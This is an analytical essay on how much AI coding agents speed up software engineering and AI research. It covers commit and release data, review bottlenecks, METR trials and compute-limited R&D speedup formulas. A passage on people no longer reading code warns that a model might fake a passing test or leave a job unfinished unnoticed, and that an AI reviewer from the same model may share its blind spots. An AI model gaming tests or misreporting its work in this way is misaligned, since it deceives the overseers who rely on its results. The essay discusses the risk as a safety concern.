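AI also leads people to take on what Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's examples include the dashboard that took two hours with AI but would have taken 40 by hand, and a web interface for following long agent runs.

The dashboard was worth less to the engineer than 40 hours of ordinary work, but presumably at least two, since she chose to spend two hours building it with AI. Each line of the dashboard is therefore worth roughly 5% to 100% of a line she would have written anyway. More generally, if AI makes a task g times as fast, the lower limit is 1/g.

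Kwa uses this reasoning to set a minimum value for barely useful code. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on such code, so it should be worth at least 4% as much as the core code they would write by hand. The minimum is higher if AI also speeds up core work. If someone building a dashboard could write core code three times as fast with AI, each hour on the dashboard would take the place of three hours' worth of hand-written core code, and the minimum would be 3/25, or 12%. But this assumes that people choose their tasks well. Someone who builds dashboards for fun may get less value from them than from the core code they could have written instead.

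Few organisations can say where their code falls between these limits. One of Lyu's interviewees couldn't put a value on a 45-fold rise in AI-written code and suggested a "swimming-pool metric" instead, meaning whether employees had more time to enjoy life outside work. Free time is a benefit, but it doesn't show whether the extra code was useful.

### AI's share and the number of commits

Researchers can also measure how much of the added code turns into something larger. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves together, and a pull request usually contains one or more commits. Daniotti and three colleagues (*Science*, 2026) compared AI's share of developers' code with the number of commits they made.

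The team trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. Its human examples came mostly from 2018, before language models could write code well. For the AI examples, one model described each human function in English and another wrote a new function from the description, so the classifier learned from pairs that did the same job. The team then ran the classifier on five million functions from GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the Python functions from US developers.

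The team compared each developer's output in quarters when they used AI more with quarters when they used it less, adjusting for trends that affected everyone. Going from no AI to a 29% share was associated with 3.6% more commits. Senior developers accounted for all of the gain, with 6.2% more commits. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, although they used AI more.

The 3.6% gain is much smaller than the 29% share might suggest. If people had kept writing as many functions by hand, a 29% share would have meant 41% more functions. If the total rose only 3.6%, people wrote about 26% fewer functions by hand (1.036 × 0.71 ≈ 0.74). On these figures, AI mostly wrote code that people would otherwise have written by hand. Output grew by more than 3.6% if each commit also became larger.

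Comparing developers with themselves rules out lasting differences in skill, but someone who starts a new project might use more AI and make more commits for that reason alone, which would inflate the estimate. Mistakes by the classifier probably lower it, because mislabeling some quarters of light AI use as heavy makes the two kinds of quarter look more alike than they are. The estimate has also changed from the 2.4% gain that Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version, released as a preprint. Neither version measures code quality, and the data end before coding agents became common.

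### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) covers the period since then. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, or agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never visibly adopted the tool, using that developer's record from exactly a year earlier. By 2025, many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI in private, so a comparison within the same year could have hidden some of the effect.

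The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool. A release is a packaged version of a project with its own version number. The last column, a rough calculation from the paper's results, divides the growth at each stage by the growth in lines. This gives the average value of an added line if that stage were the right measure of value.

| Stage | Multiple after adoption | Implied value of an added line |
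|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 100% |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 18% |
| Commits | 2.8 | 11% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 9% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 3% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 2% |

Greenblatt's guess about Anthropic can be right only if an AI-written line is worth less than a sixth of a hand-written one. If we take the table's figures literally, every row from commits down supports his guess. Meta's internal figures showed a similar gap between changes to its code and features that reached users.

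The 17.3 figure probably makes the added lines look less valuable than they are, because it averages percentage changes across developers. If one developer goes from 10 lines a week to 300 and another from 1,000 to 2,000, the average multiple is 16, but their combined output grows only 2.3-fold. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects on commits among less active developers, so the total amount of code may have grown much less than seventeenfold. Anthropic's eightfold figure isn't comparable because it measures code per engineer across the company.

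The release figure covers only developers who had already published a release in the weeks before adopting the tool, a small minority of the sample, so it misses anyone whose first release came afterwards. It also doesn't measure the size of releases. A project that publishes an update every month will have the same number of releases even if each one contains three times as many improvements.

The evidence for a causal effect is fairly strong, though weaker than a randomised trial would provide. The matched developers followed similar trends before adoption, and taking up tools unrelated to AI had very little effect. But a developer might adopt an agent because she is about to start an unusually large project, and the matching can't fully account for that.

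### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the human work that each stage still needs, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a very poor replacement for this work. If the amount of human work stays fixed and the previous stage produces A times as much, the next stage produces

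[θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

times as much. Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the previous stage's output rises by 1%, before AI. With θ = 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and 17 times as much raises it by only 26%. Even unlimited code would add almost nothing beyond that.

In practice, developers can use the time they save on coding for the later stages, so more of the gain in coding would reach releases. The elasticity is also estimated from the same shrinking gains it is meant to explain. If releases rose slowly because projects kept to a monthly schedule, the calculation would still produce a low elasticity. Kwa rules out values below 0.5 for Anthropic, but his elasticity is between coding and all other research work, so both estimates could be right.

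### More apps, no more use

Demirer and colleagues tracked new programs on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge to see whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores, modestly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, which the researchers measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four.

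A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. People have only so much time for new apps, so total use could stay level even if the apps got better, but in that case we might expect more niche apps to find small but loyal audiences. The additional apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which is true. This part of the study also has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the new apps exist because of AI.

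### Code that never ships

Releases and downloads are poor measures of how useful research code is, because most of it isn't meant to be released. A researcher might write ten versions of a training script, find that nine make the model worse, and delete those nine. She has released nothing, but she now knows which version works. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out internal software, which would include most of an AI company's research code.

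Clean-up work is also easy to miss. Anthropic's 800 fixes made a service more reliable without necessarily giving users anything new to download. Teams often put off work like this for years because it takes too much engineering time, so it can be valuable even if nobody did it before AI.

Exploratory tools can be worth building even if most of them turn out to be useless. Suppose one tool in fifty saves a team 200 hours and the rest save nothing, so the average saving is four hours per tool. If each tool takes 40 hours to build, the team loses time overall, but if each takes two hours, it saves time. Most of the code would still be worthless, and the average line would be worth far less than a line of the team's core code. Daniotti found a small sign of more exploration in the GitHub data, where a 29% AI share was associated with 2.7% more new combinations of software libraries.

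Research code may also be the kind that AI helps with most. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies of AI-assisted programming, conjectures that the gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse in mature codebases. The review found no study designed to test this. If the conjecture is right, researchers starting a new experiment could gain more than the GitHub averages suggest, while those maintaining a large, mature training system might gain less.

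These are good reasons not to apply the 2% figure for releases to Anthropic, but they don't show that an added line there is worth a third or a half of an old one, roughly what a large speedup would require. Research code has no customers whose behaviour could reveal its value, so the evidence would have to come from the company's own records. For example, Anthropic could report how much of the code it merged in a given month was still in use three months later, and how many experiments had depended on that code.

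## Time saved once AI-written code is checked

When AI writes code that a project needs, people still have to explain what they want, read the result and fix it. If checking the code takes almost as long as writing it by hand did, AI can write nearly all of a team's code and save the team very little time.

### Where the time goes

Suppose an engineer needs a 200-line change. She could write it all herself or have an agent write 180 of the lines. The hours in this example are invented.

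| Step | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and writing instructions | 1 h | 1.5 h |
| Typing and debugging her own lines | 6 h | 0.5 h |
| Waiting for the agent | 0 | 0.5 h |
| Reading the agent's code | 0 | 1.5 h |
| Correcting it | 0 | 1.5 h |
| Colleague's review | 1 h | 1.5 h |
| Total | 8 h | 7 h |

AI wrote 90% of the lines, but the team saved only one hour out of eight. The engineer saved an hour and a half, while her colleague lost half an hour because unfamiliar code took longer to review. One more hour of corrections would have cancelled the saving. If the team had skipped the colleague's review of the agent's version, it would have saved two and a half hours, but mostly by checking less.

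More generally, let k be the time people spend on an AI-written line, including instructions, waiting, checking and corrections, as a fraction of the time a hand-written line takes. If the team needs the same code either way, then

fraction of coding time saved = s × (1 − k)

where s is the share of AI-written code. With a share of 90%, the team saves 72% of its coding time if k is 0.2 and 18% if k is 0.8. If k is above 1, it loses time. In the example, k is about 0.84, counting everything except the first hour of planning.

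Engineers' accounts confirm that checking AI output takes time. *Balancing AI tensions*, a report by Baolin and Harvey for Google's software research programme DORA, describes 1,110 written comments that Google engineers made in the third quarter of 2025. Engineers said AI sped up all ten kinds of work in the analysis, from writing code to learning, but they also complained about checking its output in all ten. One said they spent less time writing code but more time "babysitting the AI". Others said that developers could now produce large changes quickly, but reviewers still had to read every line.

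Comments like these can't show whether people save more time than they spend checking the code. Earlier questions in the survey may also have prompted people to write about code generation.

The time spent checking and correcting each line has probably fallen since then. Anthropic reports that its staff corrected Claude, redirected it or took over from it less and less often over the year to mid-2026, even on the hardest tasks. Many of them thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. Better code takes less time to correct, but reading it takes just as long unless people trust it enough to read less of it.

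### What Google's figures imply

Google has twice published the share of code written by AI alongside a measure of speed. In 2022, single-line suggestions supplied 2.6% of the characters in new code. Tabachnyk and Nikolov found that engineers who received them had 6% shorter coding iterations than a control group. A coding iteration is the time between one build or test of the program and the next.

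By the formula above, a 2.6% share can't save more than 2.6% of coding time, even if nobody checks the suggestions. The rest of the savings may have come from work other than typing. For example, a suggestion can spare an engineer from looking up a function's name. It can also prevent a mistake that would break the build, since Google's tool filtered out most suggestions that wouldn't compile. But engineers may just have run builds more often. Someone who builds every 9.4 minutes instead of every ten has 6% shorter iterations but may take just as long to finish the job.

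In 2025, Fitzpatrick put the share at 30% and the estimated gain in engineering velocity at 10%. She described the gain as time that engineers could spend on other priorities, but did not explain how Google measured it. If engineers worked 10% faster, they could do the same work in about 9% fewer hours. What that implies about checking depends on how much of their time went to coding:

| Fraction of working time spent coding | Coding time saved | Implied k |
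|---|---|---|
| One-third | 27% | 0.1 |
| Half | 18% | 0.4 |
| All of it | 9% | 0.7 |

The same two figures are therefore consistent with AI-written lines taking a tenth as much time as hand-written ones, or more than two-thirds as much. Fitzpatrick's 10% also includes AI's help with code reviews, testing and migrations. If some of the gain came from those tasks, AI-written code saved less time and k was higher.

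The share rose more than tenfold between the two reports, while the gain went from 6% to 10%. The earlier gain is in the time between builds and the later one is in engineering as a whole, so these figures don't show that each further point of share saved less time.

### METR's trial and the attempt to repeat it

The best-known measurement of time saved comes from METR's randomised trial of February to June 2025, the same trial that suggested AI writes longer code. Experienced open-source developers recorded how long they took on 246 tasks from their own projects, and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them.

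Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but developers believed AI had shortened them by about 20%.

Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, told Fortune that developers spent a lot of time cleaning up AI's code to make it fit their projects. Others lost time writing prompts or waiting for results. The developers also knew their projects well enough to write many changes quickly without help, which left less time for AI to save.

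The trial is now mainly useful as evidence about how people perceive the time they save. It tested tools that predate most of the improvement in coding agents, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic or Google in late 2026. However, people could misjudge the time they save with better tools for the same reasons. They easily notice that they are typing less, while their checking is spread through the day in small pieces.

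METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the original trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

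METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers who disliked working without AI chose not to take part or didn't submit certain tasks. AI probably helps most with those developers and tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out even one such task can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9.5 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts her time from 110 hours to 87.5, a saving of about 20%. If she leaves out the tenth task, the experiment measures a saving of 5%.

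Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had submitted when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away more people who disliked working without AI.

METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than those in early 2025. It called the experiment "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Developers' reluctance to work without AI doesn't show how large the increase is either, because developers in the original trial believed AI had sped them up when it hadn't.

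METR considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the experiment, but even more of them might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same task keeps developers from holding tasks back, and METR has since tried this in the pilot that compared two Claude models.

### More code, but few more finished tasks

These trials measure only the time a developer spends on a task, not the time colleagues spend reviewing the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied whole companies, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

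Chen and Stratton compared the change at each firm after it adopted AI with the change over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all. They assume that without AI, all of these firms would have followed similar trends. They find this plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials of the tools delayed adoption longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably had little to do with how fast each firm was growing.

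They estimated separate effects for assistants, which suggest code as people work, and for agents:

| Outcome | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | Small increase, not significant | Small increase, not significant; a rise above 12% is unlikely |

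A task counted as complete once its code was in use. Even if completed tasks had grown by 12%, the upper limit, they would have grown less than half as much as lines of code. Tasks could have become larger, which would hide some of the gain, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time didn't change.

They attribute the gap for agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers therefore had more changes to review and more work to do on each. For example, suppose a team used to spend 50 hours a week reviewing 100 pull requests at 30 minutes each. If it now has 123 pull requests and each takes 35 minutes, review takes almost 72 hours, over 40% more.

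Other explanations could account for part of the gap. Firms might have used the time they saved to do the same work with fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8% for engineers. Jellyfish, in its summary of an earlier version of the study covering 500 firms, suggests that engineers may have spent the time on testing and repairing old code. People may also have built useful tools without recording them as tasks, so a count of completed tasks would miss them.

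### A company that doubled its pull requests

A company can avoid a review bottleneck by checking code less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company let engineers use AI coding tools without a spending limit. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

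By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI wrote about 90% of all pull requests. The median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the increase.

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, to remove changes that affected everyone, they estimated that AI use had raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows as people use AI more. In their main estimates, developers' output rose about 12% when they first used AI, and most of the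 gain came later.

The gain was much larger in newer code. Developers produced 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's early result, since the developers it studied were experienced contributors to existing projects.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Reviewers therefore had about twice as many each, and the company relied more on automated review:

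| Pull requests that received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, and the fraction without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by only about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

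Despite this, the company saw little sign that quality had fallen. Engineers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the fraction of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the week or two after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But these tests are weak because, like Google's rollback figures, they miss problems that people haven't noticed yet, and because developers may have given AI the safer tasks.

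The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. He et al. counted pull requests and had no record of completed tasks, so the company they studied could have doubled its pull requests while finishing only a few more projects. Chen and Stratton's results also average over many firms and include engineers who rarely used the tools, whereas the company in the other study used AI unusually heavily.

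A team that is short of reviewers can let changes queue or review some of them less carefully. Suppose reviewers can read 100 changes a week and engineers start submitting 200. If the team reads every change carefully, it still merges 100 a week and the queue grows. If it approves half after only an automated check and reads the rest, it can merge all 200. Its count of merged pull requests would double, but the team would need to count finished work and later faults to know whether it had saved time.

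### Evidence from public projects

Open-source code also shows both more review work and more changes without review, according to two studies cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review. The changes that people review can therefore take more rounds even when there is less review overall.

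*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests on GitHub were reviewed less often than human ones, although the gap narrowed from May 2025. Maintainers also merged agents' changes faster in every month of the study. The changes may have been simpler, or reviewers may have looked at them less carefully, so a quick merge isn't evidence of time saved on checking.

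Josh King, chief technology officer of the AI company &above, told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that his teams had gone from three or four open pull requests on a project to more than 20, and that code review was now about half of a developer's job. If developers can't review any faster, then by Amdahl's law, AI that did the other half instantly could at most double the amount of work they finish.

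### Letting AI do the checking

Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change. The company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached users.

This is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer, because the bugs had got past Anthropic's usual checks. It is much weaker evidence for removing human reviewers, because the test covers only bugs that caused incidents and leaves out the ones people had already caught.

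Suppose people catch 80 of every 100 bugs and the other 20 cause incidents. An AI reviewer that catches a third of those 20 would reduce the incidents to about 13. If the company then stopped human review, the result would depend on how many of the other 80 the AI caught. About 21 bugs would get through if it caught 90% of them, slightly more than with people alone, and about 53 would get through if it caught half. Anthropic's figure of a third is consistent with either outcome.

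The company also doesn't report how many false alarms the AI reviewer raised. If the tool flagged ten harmless lines for every real bug, engineers would spend some of the saved time dismissing its comments. Google's engineers must also decide who should receive AI comments. Baolin and Harvey recommend showing them to authors while they write the code, so that fewer problems reach a reviewer.

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the median wait for a first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the author and reviewer were different AI products and 4.7 minutes when they were the same product, so speed isn't the obstacle to automated review. But reviews by a different product covered only about 1.6% of the pull requests that agents wrote. An AI reviewer from the same company as the author could share its blind spots. For instance, if a model misunderstands what a function should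 do, another copy may make the same mistake and approve the code.

### When people stop reading the code

Some researchers at AI companies now read very little of the code they use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. Roon, the OpenAI researcher who said AI does all of their coding, thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

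Reading less code saves time immediately but may cause problems later. A bug in training code can affect the model itself, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that fixing it may then mean retraining the model. The bug may also go unnoticed. The study by He and colleagues looked for bug fixes only within 14 days of a merge, so it would miss a fault that appears when a training run finishes two months later.

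People who don't read the code may also become worse at checking it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Anthropic quotes an employee describing days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". On those days, some of the time saved earlier goes into working out what the code does.

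Checking only the final result is also a safety risk, because people are less likely to notice if a model has faked a passing test or left part of a job unfinished. If the same model also reviews the code, people may not discover the problem until other work depends on it.

People can understand their work without reading every line of code. A researcher can learn a lot from a well-designed test or from repeating an experiment, and many one-off scripts aren't worth reading closely. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to test understanding directly. Auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that research.

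A company could need fairly few audits. If staff didn't understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they didn't understand 5%, it would take 90 audits. The meetings would last about 90 minutes, so staff would spend most of the time understanding their projects well enough to pass. That time is part of what AI-written code requires, and a company that leaves it out will overestimate how much time AI saves.

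## How much of AI research depends on coding

Even if AI-written code needed no checking, faster coding would shorten only part of a research project. The researcher would still have to choose a question, wait for the experiment to run and work out what the result means.

### One project, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing near-duplicate pages from a model's training data makes the model better at mathematics. The hours in this example are invented.

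| Step | What she does | Hours without AI | Hours with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Reads earlier work and decides that duplicates are worth studying | 6 | 6 |
| Designing the experiment | Decides which models to train, on what data, and how to compare them | 8 | 8 |
| Writing the code | Writes and debugs the filter and the training script | 40 | 10 |
| Running the experiment | Requests time on the cluster, starts the runs and watches for crashes | 8 | 4 |
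| Reading the results | Plots the scores and checks whether the difference could be chance | 12 | 9 |
| Deciding what to do next | Drops the idea, repeats the test or tries a larger model | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 80 | 43 |

The agent makes coding four times as fast. It also saves some time on running the experiment and reading the results, because both involve small pieces of code. The project takes 43 hours instead of 80, so she works 1.86 times as fast. If the agent had sped up only the coding, she would have worked 1.6 times as fast.

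These hours don't include the wait for compute. If the runs take five working days, she used to get her answer after 15 days and now gets it after a little over ten, about 1.45 times as fast. She can work on something else while she waits, but she can't plan the follow-up experiment until she sees the result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence on which research steps agents help with. Between January and August 2026, the company's research staff increased their use of agents for every kind of research task, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text that agents produced. But that share would be small even if agents were good at planning, because a plan takes far fewer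 words than a program.

### Coding's share of the week

Kwa's estimate that Anthropic's researchers have more than doubled in speed assumes that they used to spend half their time coding. Ordinary developers spend much less. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth et al., 2026), a paper on measuring developer productivity at Microsoft, cites research in which writing new code takes up only about 15% of the average developer's day, or 25–30% with testing and debugging. It also cites a finding that AI can cut the time for certain coding tasks by up to 56%. Even if AI did so for all new code, developers would save only about 8% of their day.

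The 25–30% figure is a better comparison for Kwa's 50%, because coding agents also test and debug. In his simplest model, producing eight times as much code makes researchers 1.68 times as fast if coding took up 25% of their week, and 1.87 times as fast if it took up 30%. His conclusion therefore holds only if AI researchers spent considerably more of their time on code than the average developer does.

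Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One said that most jobs in AI combine research with engineering, and that people who don't do the engineering almost always manage those who do. Six stressed the importance of planning, but it seemed to take little time of its own. From some of their descriptions, Owen concluded that agents able to implement experiments and fix bugs might automate half of researchers' working hours.

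The interviews support Kwa's 50% fairly well, but they rely on eight people's descriptions of their work rather than records of their hours. The more senior interviewees also spent less time on engineering. One interviewee thought that writing new code yourself, and noticing every decision you have to make, is part of doing good research. If so, some of the time that researchers count as coding is spent on design, and an agent that writes the code won't save all of their coding time.

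The estimate needs the share of time that people spent coding before AI, so it helps that the interviews took place before coding agents were in wide use. A survey today would give a lower share. In the invented project, coding fell from 50% of the researcher's hours to 23% (10 of 43). Using 23% in the formula would suggest that AI can't save her much time, but the share is low only because AI has already cut her coding hours.

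Better records of how researchers spend their time would help. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into more than sixty tasks, grouped into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. If researchers logged their hours against this list, laboratories could at least see which tasks now fill the time once spent on coding.

### Waiting for compute

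Suppose a laboratory's cluster can run ten experiments at once and each takes two days, so it can finish 35 a week. If researchers used to prepare only 20 a week, faster coding could raise the number completed to 35, but any further experiments would have to wait for the cluster.

In practice the limit is less sharp, because researchers can make their experiments smaller or run only the most promising ones. Greenblatt's rule of thumb allows for this:

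R&D speedup = (researcher speedup)^0.55 × (compute multiple)^0.45

Kwa explains the formula in an appendix to Redwood Research's post on the Mythos poll. If employees worked X times as fast and had X times as much compute for experiments, research should go X times as fast, so the exponents add up to one. If compute stays the same, the compute factor is 1. Kwa calculates that his researcher speedup of 2.83 then makes R&D 1.77 times as fast, and that doubling the speed of R&D would require a researcher speedup of 3.52.

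Greenblatt applies the rule only to research on algorithms and training methods, which he thinks accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from training models on more compute, and faster researchers don't speed that up. AI progress as a whole therefore speeds up by a factor of

⅔ × (R&D speedup) + ⅓

If researchers work 2.83 times as fast, AI progress is 1.51 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, they would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

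The extra step matters for safety policy because Anthropic uses a doubling of its overall AI progress as a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Kwa thinks the company would reach the threshold at a researcher speedup of about 3.5, but on Greenblatt's figures that speedup would double only the research part of that progress. Greenblatt adds that a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, seems to require a speedup of about 8 to reach the threshold.

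He is also unsure of the exponents, and considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible either way round. The table shows how much they matter.

| Exponents (researchers, compute) | R&D speedup if researchers are 2.83 times as fast | AI progress speedup in the same case | Researcher speedup needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 2.07 | 1.71 | 3.7 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 5.3 |
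| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 21 |

Greenblatt trusts the rule only for increases of less than about 30-fold, and others expect a harder limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an argument from Epoch AI that if research needs both ideas and experiments, and neither can easily replace the other, a shortage of compute would eventually stop AI from accelerating its own development. Epoch knew of no good estimate of how easily one can replace the other. As an example, it cited a study of US manufacturing that estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7.

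We can put an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 into the CES function that Kwa uses, with researchers and compute as the inputs and Greenblatt's exponents as their weights. A researcher speedup of 2.83 then makes R&D 1.67 times as fast, slightly less than the 1.77 from Greenblatt's rule. But under the CES function, R&D could become at most 6.4 times as fast, however fast researchers became, whereas Greenblatt's rule has no maximum. The choice between the function and the rule therefore matters much more for forecasts of an intelligence explosion than for estimates of today's speedup. Factories are a poor guide to research, since a researcher who is short of compute can often find a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

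### Getting more from each experiment

AI coding help can also let researchers use their compute better. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which reports interviews with AI researchers, lists better experiment design, fewer subtle bugs and better allocation of resources among the possible gains. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments a month and bugs ruin 30 of them. If an agent's checks reduce that to 10, the team gets 90 useful results instead of 70, as if it had 29% more compute. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make R&D about 12% faster. If the agent also rewrote the training code to run twice as fast, the same cluster could run twice as many experiments, which would make R&D another 37% faster.

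Adding all of these gains to Greenblatt's estimate would probably count some of them twice. Researchers who worked twice as fast without AI would also have more time to find bugs and speed up their code, so his exponent of 0.55 should already include some of the benefit. Smaller experiments can't always replace large ones. Forethought notes that some new algorithms work only at large scale, so a team that ran only small tests would miss them.

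Coding agents also use compute. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of compute a day through them, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000. The hardware probably costs OpenAI less than that, but some of it could have run experiments instead. Three of the people Owen interviewed thought compute might hold back automation because laboratories might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models.

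Kwa says laboratories' compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule makes R&D about 1.6 times as fast each year even if researchers don't speed up. This growth in compute makes it hard to measure what coding agents have contributed. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but its compute had also grown significantly, so better agents may explain only part of the rise.

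### Agents that did all the engineering

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when AI makes the decisions as well as writing the code. They took the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credit and separate credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

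The AI agents wrote and debugged essentially 100% of the code and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. Even so, the agents made little progress on either research question, and the graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the original authors' early approaches. Their decisions after that were poor. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other was supposed to design a tool that detects when a model's data have changed. It tried six approaches on small tests, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such tool could work. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human graders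 later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats, and each left more than half of its credit for using the model unspent.

This is a small study, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and were co-authors of the study. Some of its lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI self-improvement will soon run out of control. But the agents' own review tool never accepted either paper, so bias probably doesn't explain the result, unless the tool rejects everything. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models, which might have done better.

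The result is strong evidence that a laboratory could not have handed these projects over completely to an agent, but much weaker evidence against a speedup, because researchers don't usually leave an agent alone for six days. If one of the original authors had checked the work after five hours and told the agent to use better data, the project might have gone well, and the author would still have avoided weeks of engineering.

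OpenAI has data on this more common arrangement. It used an AI system to classify its researchers' agent sessions by outcome and by how long a person would have needed for the task. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took. A researcher who made two ten-minute corrections to a six-hour task would still keep most of the time saved, but she might lose much more of it if she had to follow the agent's work closely to know when to step in.

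### How much judgement ordinary progress needs

Anthropic replies to the argument about judgement that AI research rarely advances through great insights, and that Claude is good at the incremental work in between. Owen's interviews partly support this, since planning seemed to take researchers little time.

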